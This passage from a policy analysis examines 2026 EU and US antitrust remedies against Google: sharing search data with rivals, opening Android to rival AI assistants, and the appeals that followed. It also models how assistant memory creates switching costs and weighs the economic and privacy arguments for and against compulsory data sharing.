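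On July 16, 2026, the Commission specified what Google must share instead. The new data include what people typed, where each result appeared on the page, whether they clicked, and how long they stayed. If data lose 10% of their value each month, they keep 98% of it after a week and 62% after 4.5 months.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Search index and user interactions | Queries, rankings, clicks and views |
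| How often | Index once, interactions a limited number of times | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
| For how long | Within the six-year judgment | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Allowed uses | Search engines, search ads and AI assistants | Improving search only |
| Checks on recipients | Audits and yearly recertification | Audits before access, within six months and then yearly |

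The legal website FindLaw describes the American schedule for releasing the data. Index data describe web pages, so one release is useful for a while. Interaction data go out of date faster, so a cap on the number of releases reduces their value more than it would reduce the value of index data.

AI chatbots can receive the European data if they search the web. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search component finds and ranks pages just as an ordinary search engine does. To qualify, a chatbot's provider must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Either way, it needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU.

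The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically. A chatbot developer could use them to find better sources for an answer, but not to improve how its main model writes or reasons. The American licence looks looser. The court read it as allowing companies to improve their algorithms, as long as the purpose is a competitive search or AI product. (Companies can also buy Google's search results as a stopgap while they build their own search engines, but may not train language models on those.)

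Google can charge the cost of preparing and sending the data plus a reasonable return. It may add a margin for very large recipients, which could matter to OpenAI.

Both orders cover searches on Google, not conversations with ChatGPT. They could stop Google from using its search data to overtake other assistants, but the recipients of the data include OpenAI, which already has the most popular assistant. If the data help recipients as intended, they may make ChatGPT's lead more secure.

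Making OpenAI share conversations would pose a harder privacy problem than making Google share search queries. The Commission has Google remove rare terms and unusually long queries, and link at most three queries from one user. Google shares only the first query of each session from AI Mode, its conversational search. Applying the same rules to conversations would remove most of what an assistant's developer could learn from them, since users usually correct a mistake in a later message and a leader's extra data help most with unusual tasks.

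The Commission could test whether the sharing works by withholding a random tenth of the shared queries for six months, then asking people to rate recipients' results without knowing which queries the recipients had seen. Market share would be a slower and noisier measure. If results improved no more for the shared queries than for the withheld ones, the data would be of little use. The test should score rare queries separately, because Cliqz's results for popular queries stopped improving once it had used a fifth of its data.

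### Opening phones and accounts to rival agents

An agent needs access more than data. A second decision from July 2026 requires Google to let rival AI services use Android features on the same terms as its own. The Law Society of Ireland's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* gives two examples. Users will be able to call their preferred assistant by voice, as they now do with "Hey Google", and have it carry out actions in their apps.

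This removes an advantage unrelated to the quality of Gemini's answers. An agent that can't open the calendar can't move an appointment, however good its model is. The access has to be continuous, because an agent that loses it for a day may miss a payment. Users should also grant it through a permission they can withdraw, rather than a copied password.

Regulators could test the rule by giving Gemini and its rivals the same hundred tasks on the same phone, before and after Google opens the phone to them. Suppose Gemini completes 90 tasks both times, while a rival completes 50 before the change and 80 after it. The gap has shrunk from 40 tasks to 10, and the remaining gap may exist only because Gemini is the better agent.

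The decision covers only Android. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse also depend on access to email, banks and shops, and any company that owns both an agent and a popular app could favour its own agent. Interoperability also cannot transfer a user's trust from one agent to another.

### The appeals in late 2026

Both sides have appealed the American judgment. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want to keep the finding against Google but overturn the decision to allow payments. State enforcers warned in October that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that it won by having the better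 product. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026.

Google and the enforcers still disagree about what the judgment requires. In October, ten months after the court issued it, Google complained that the enforcers were demanding measures that went beyond the judgment.

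Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the courts found Google guilty but let it keep the means it had used to break the law. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. His criticism is strongest on payments, since Google can still use its monopoly profits to outbid rivals for default placement. It is weaker on selling Chrome, because a new owner could also sell the default to Google.

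In Europe, Google appealed against both July decisions on September 29, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data, open Android to AI rivals*. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the order on search data during the appeal. Unless the court agrees, Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, almost three years after the obligation took effect.

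### An assistant that people keep for its memory

In a hypothetical market, one assistant has 80 million users and its only rival has 20 million. People like the two equally in blind tests without any personal history, and extra conversations would improve neither assistant. But the leader's users would lose their long histories with it if they left. In the earlier two-product model, the feedback from data (g) is then 0, and the switching cost (c) might be 4.

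Each month the leader loses about 1.4 million users and wins back 0.4 million, so half of its lead will be gone in about 19 months. If a regulator made it share all its training data with the rival, these numbers would not change, because the rival's model is already as good and the data would not improve it. The rival would receive millions of conversations from users who never chose it, and a user who wanted to leave the leader would still have to start over.

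If the regulator instead makes histories portable and c falls to 2, half of the lead disappears in two and a half months. If the rule covers conversations but not the inferred profile, c might fall only to 3, and the same decline would take about seven months. A choice screen would help less, because users would still lose as much by moving.

A regulator could recognise such a market by two signs: newcomers would split evenly between the two products, and people with long histories would leave less often than people with short ones. The second sign is weaker on its own, because the people who like an assistant best stay longest. A better test would be to offer a full transfer to a random group of users and see how many more of them switch than users who did not get the offer.

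### The case against intervention

In Hagiu and Wright's model of firms that learn from customers, compulsory data sharing can leave customers worse off, because firms that can get data without winning customers have less reason to offer them a good deal.

In a simplified example with two periods, an incumbent's product is worth $10 more to customers than it costs to supply, thanks to its data. Without any data, an entrant's product is worth $8 more than it costs, and that difference would rise to $18 after one period with customers.

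Without sharing, the incumbent can earn $2 per customer in the second period if it keeps them in the first, so it is willing to sell at $2 below cost, which would give customers $12 of value. The entrant has to sell its $8 product at $4 below cost to win them. In the second period, the entrant has the data, charges $8 above cost and leaves customers with $10. Customers get $22 over both periods.

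With sharing, the entrant's product is worth $18 from the start, and the incumbent can offer only $10 by selling at cost. The entrant charges $8 above cost in both periods, so each customer gets $20 over the two periods. Sharing leaves each customer $2 worse off and raises the entrant's profit per customer from $4 to $16, because neither firm has to compete for the data.

The result depends on the entrant being good enough to win without shared data. If its product were worth only $3 without data and $13 with it, the incumbent would keep the customers in the absence of sharing, and they would end up with $9 over the two periods. Sharing would raise that to $20. Gemini and Claude have grown quickly without access to ChatGPT's conversations, so the assistant market in 2026 looks more like the case where sharing does harm. Sharing seems more likely to help in web search, where Google has had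 90% of the market for many years.

Privacy is a more immediate objection. Google told Politico that its security team took less than two hours to link searches, including some about pregnancy, to named people under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission later revised the rules, and says that contracts and audits make the remaining risk insignificant. Google replies that nobody could reliably detect a recipient that broke its contract. Google has an obvious interest in the outcome, and it confirmed that it had paid several respondents to the public consultation to take part. But the risk is real, and it would be greater with conversations, in which people describe their illnesses and marriages at length.

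Regulators also risk imposing a remedy on a market that is still changing. ChatGPT's share of users fell below half in early 2026 without any order from a regulator, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American business customers within a year. A rule written for chat windows in 2024 might not have covered agents at all. Audits and legal reviews also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, so regulation meant to restrain the market leader can end up protecting it.

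The counterargument is that waiting is risky too. The American government sued Google in October 2020, and the case is still on appeal. A case against OpenAI filed the day ChatGPT launched and moving at the same speed would still be unfinished at the end of 2028. In the two-product model, a small lead can double in nine periods if feedback is strong enough, and once a lead is obvious, it takes a much better rival or a much harsher remedy to undo it.

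Neither argument applies equally to every remedy. Portability and one-year limits on default contracts cost little, and a government can repeal them if they prove unnecessary. Even if the lead was going to fade anyway, they let people who want to leave do so sooner. Compulsory sharing needs much stronger evidence that the leader stays ahead because of its data, since nobody can take back conversations once rivals have copied them.

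Regulators could start collecting that evidence now. In March 2025 the Commission asked Google for one week of Irish search data to check its anonymisation. Google supplied the data in July, the Commission found inconsistencies, and a corrected version arrived in September.
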